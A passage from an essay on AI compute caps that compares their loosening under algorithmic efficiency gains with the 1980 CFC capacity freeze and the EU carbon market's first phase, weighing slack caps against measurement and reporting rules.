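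It is harder to say how far any cap would be above today's largest training runs. Developers often do not publish their training compute, and in 2025 Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates for only some well-known models. There seems to be no reliable public figure for OpenAI's Astra, one of the leading models of 2026. As a rough guide, a run on 100,000 H100s for 100 days, at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, would use about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If that were the largest run in the world, Aguirre's cap would be nearly three times as high, and training compute growing fivefold a year would reach it in about eight months.

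The lower cap would have constrained developers immediately, even in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about three times the permitted compute, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used about five times. Scher and colleagues thought that between 50 and 100 existing models exceeded their limit. They chose this limit partly because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, and they considered a cap that was too high far worse than one that was too low.

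### Why a fixed cap loosens

Even once a compute cap binds, it would allow steadily more capable models if it never changed, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP two years from now would train a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today.

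Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a wide range of 5 to 14 months. The table converts those limits into yearly efficiency gains and shows how far a fixed cap would loosen.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (halving every 14 months) | 1.8 | 3.3 | 20 |
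| 3 times | 3 | 9 | 243 |
| 5.3 times (halving every 5 months) | 5.3 | 28 | 4,096 |

Miotti and Wasil recommended a cap of 10^24 FLOP in October 2023, and Scher and colleagues recommended the same cap two years later. If efficiency tripled in each of those years, the second cap was nine times looser than the first. It would have had to be about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to be equally strict.

Governments could lower the cap each year to compensate, but they would soon run into practical limits. A cap of 10^24 divided by three every year would fall to 10^22 in a little over four years, and 16 H100s can do that much training in a week. The smallest cluster that inspectors needed to monitor would also shrink, from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be practical and consider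 it morally undesirable.

This is why their plan restricts research into training methods, not just compute. The research restrictions are the most intrusive part of the plan, and they admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. But without them, a compute cap could probably only delay more capable systems. The chip plan in Mint likewise suggests that its pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient.

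Someone would also need the power to change the cap. Aguirre would let an international agency lower it as algorithms improve, and Anthropic would review its threshold at least once a year. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change the cap immediately in an urgent case, but only for 30 days. After that, the change would need the approval of the executive council, initially the United States and China, and either could veto it. The Community's unanimity rule had the same drawback, since a single member state could block a change. If the cap instead fell every year unless both governments agreed to stop it, neither could block a reduction alone, although no fixed schedule could account in advance for every change in efficiency.

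A limit based on capability would avoid some of this work. Better algorithms generally improve a model's perplexity, so a limit of the kind OpenAI suggests would account for them automatically. Regulators would still have to define the measure as carefully as they would plant capacity, because perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model divides that text into pieces. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability. Compute can be estimated before a model is trained, but they object that nobody can confidently predict at that stage what the model will be able to do.

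### Where chips and CFCs differ

A fixed cap on compute becomes weaker as developers need less compute for each model. The CFC case has no real equivalent to this problem. A tonne of CFC-11 released in 1990 was as destructive as one released in 1980, so a fixed limit in tonnes kept restricting the same amount of damage. Efficiency improvements even helped, since an aerosol company that put less CFC into each can did less damage.

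Many factories damaged the ozone layer by small amounts over decades, so one plant that exceeded its limit mattered little if total output fell. Supporters of strict compute caps, however, fear that one dangerous model could do serious harm by itself, and others can copy a model once its developer has released it. If they are right, a cap on total or average compute would be the wrong tool, and each training run would need its own limit. Totals matter more if the main dangers come from widespread use.

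CFC regulators had a better idea of the damage they were preventing than AI regulators do. Their estimates of ozone loss changed over time and had wide ranges, but scientists could at least calculate how the loss would vary with the quantity of CFCs released. Nobody can calculate how the risk of catastrophe varies with training compute, so any particular cap, high or low, is hard to defend.

Chips are easier to control than CFCs were in one respect. Ten European companies made CFCs in 1980, while only one company in the world, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and it depends on a single German firm for their mirrors. Governments could probably slow the supply of new chips by controlling a few suppliers like these, but they would still have to find the chips already sold.

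### The first phase of the EU carbon market

The 1980 freeze is only one case, and a slack cap does not always last as long. In 2005 the European Union began a carbon market for power stations and heavy industry. Companies needed one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted, and the total number of allowances was the cap. National governments set that number for the first three-year phase and gave nearly all the allowances away. They relied mostly on estimates to set it because they had few verified figures for the plants.

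The first verified figures appeared in spring 2006. Companies had emitted about 2 billion tonnes in 2005 and received roughly 4 per cent more allowances than they needed. The price had reached about €30 a tonne in April but fell by more than half within weeks. By the end of 2007 an allowance was almost worthless, partly because companies could not save leftover allowances for the second phase.

The cap may have reduced emissions despite the surplus. Companies faced a substantial price for allowances in 2005 and early 2006, and economists have estimated that emissions were a few per cent lower than they would otherwise have been. Some of the spare allowances may therefore have been left over because companies had cut their emissions.

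Governments then used the data they had collected to set a cap for 2008 to 2012 about 6.5 per cent below 2005 emissions. This took three years, whereas the Community did not replace its 1980 capacity freeze with production limits until the end of the decade. The carbon market had three advantages. Its first phase had an end date, so governments had to choose a new cap even if they liked the old one. Each plant had to report verified emissions. Anyone could also see from the falling price that there were too many allowances, whereas CFC producers' idle plant was visible mainly to officials who read the Commission's reports.

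Tightening the cap once did not prevent a second, larger surplus when the recession that began in 2008 reduced emissions. The European Union later created a reserve that withdraws allowances when too many are in circulation, so the cap now depends less on a single forecast of demand.

### Starting with a slack cap

The main argument for starting with a loose cap is that governments are more likely to agree to it. Spare capacity made the 1980 freeze easier to accept, and the freeze established that the Community could restrict CFCs, which may have made later controls easier to propose. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States and China are not yet willing to ban large training runs. A high cap might persuade both governments to accept inspections, which they could later use to verify compliance with a stricter cap.

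This argument is weaker for compute than it was for CFCs, because the slack would disappear so quickly. A European producer in 1980 could expect years of growth before the freeze affected it. To give AI developers room for 16 years of fivefold annual growth, a cap would have to be more than 100 billion times the size of the largest current training run. No sensible government would set a cap that high. Companies would understand that any realistic cap might restrict their next few models, so they would have good reason to oppose it from the start.

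Better measurement is a stronger reason. The carbon market's slack first phase produced the data for a tighter second phase. Governments know little about the latest training runs, and inspectors need practice before mistakes become serious. But governments can collect data without setting a cap. In the staged plan by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would first track chips, exchange information and give notice of large training runs, and agree on limits only later. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, similarly recommends preparing transparency rules and verification technology now. They are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but think it would be impossible to do well without preparation.

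Reporting rules of this kind are also less likely to give false assurance, because a register of training runs would be harder to present as a limit. The Commission promoted its slack cap abroad as a serious control, and a government could do the same with a cap of 10^27 FLOP while every developer stayed below it.

The other objection to a slack cap is that it can delay a tighter one. The Community kept its slack cap for most of a decade, but a few years of waiting added only modestly to the expected ozone loss. Scher and colleagues fear that waiting on AI could be much worse, because once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. By then, more chips would also have spread around the world. Their argument assumes that a dangerous model could arrive soon, which many experts dispute. Even so, if the delay lasted seven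 years, as it did between the 1980 Decision and the Montreal Protocol, the largest training run would grow by a factor of 16,000 to 78,000 at recent rates.
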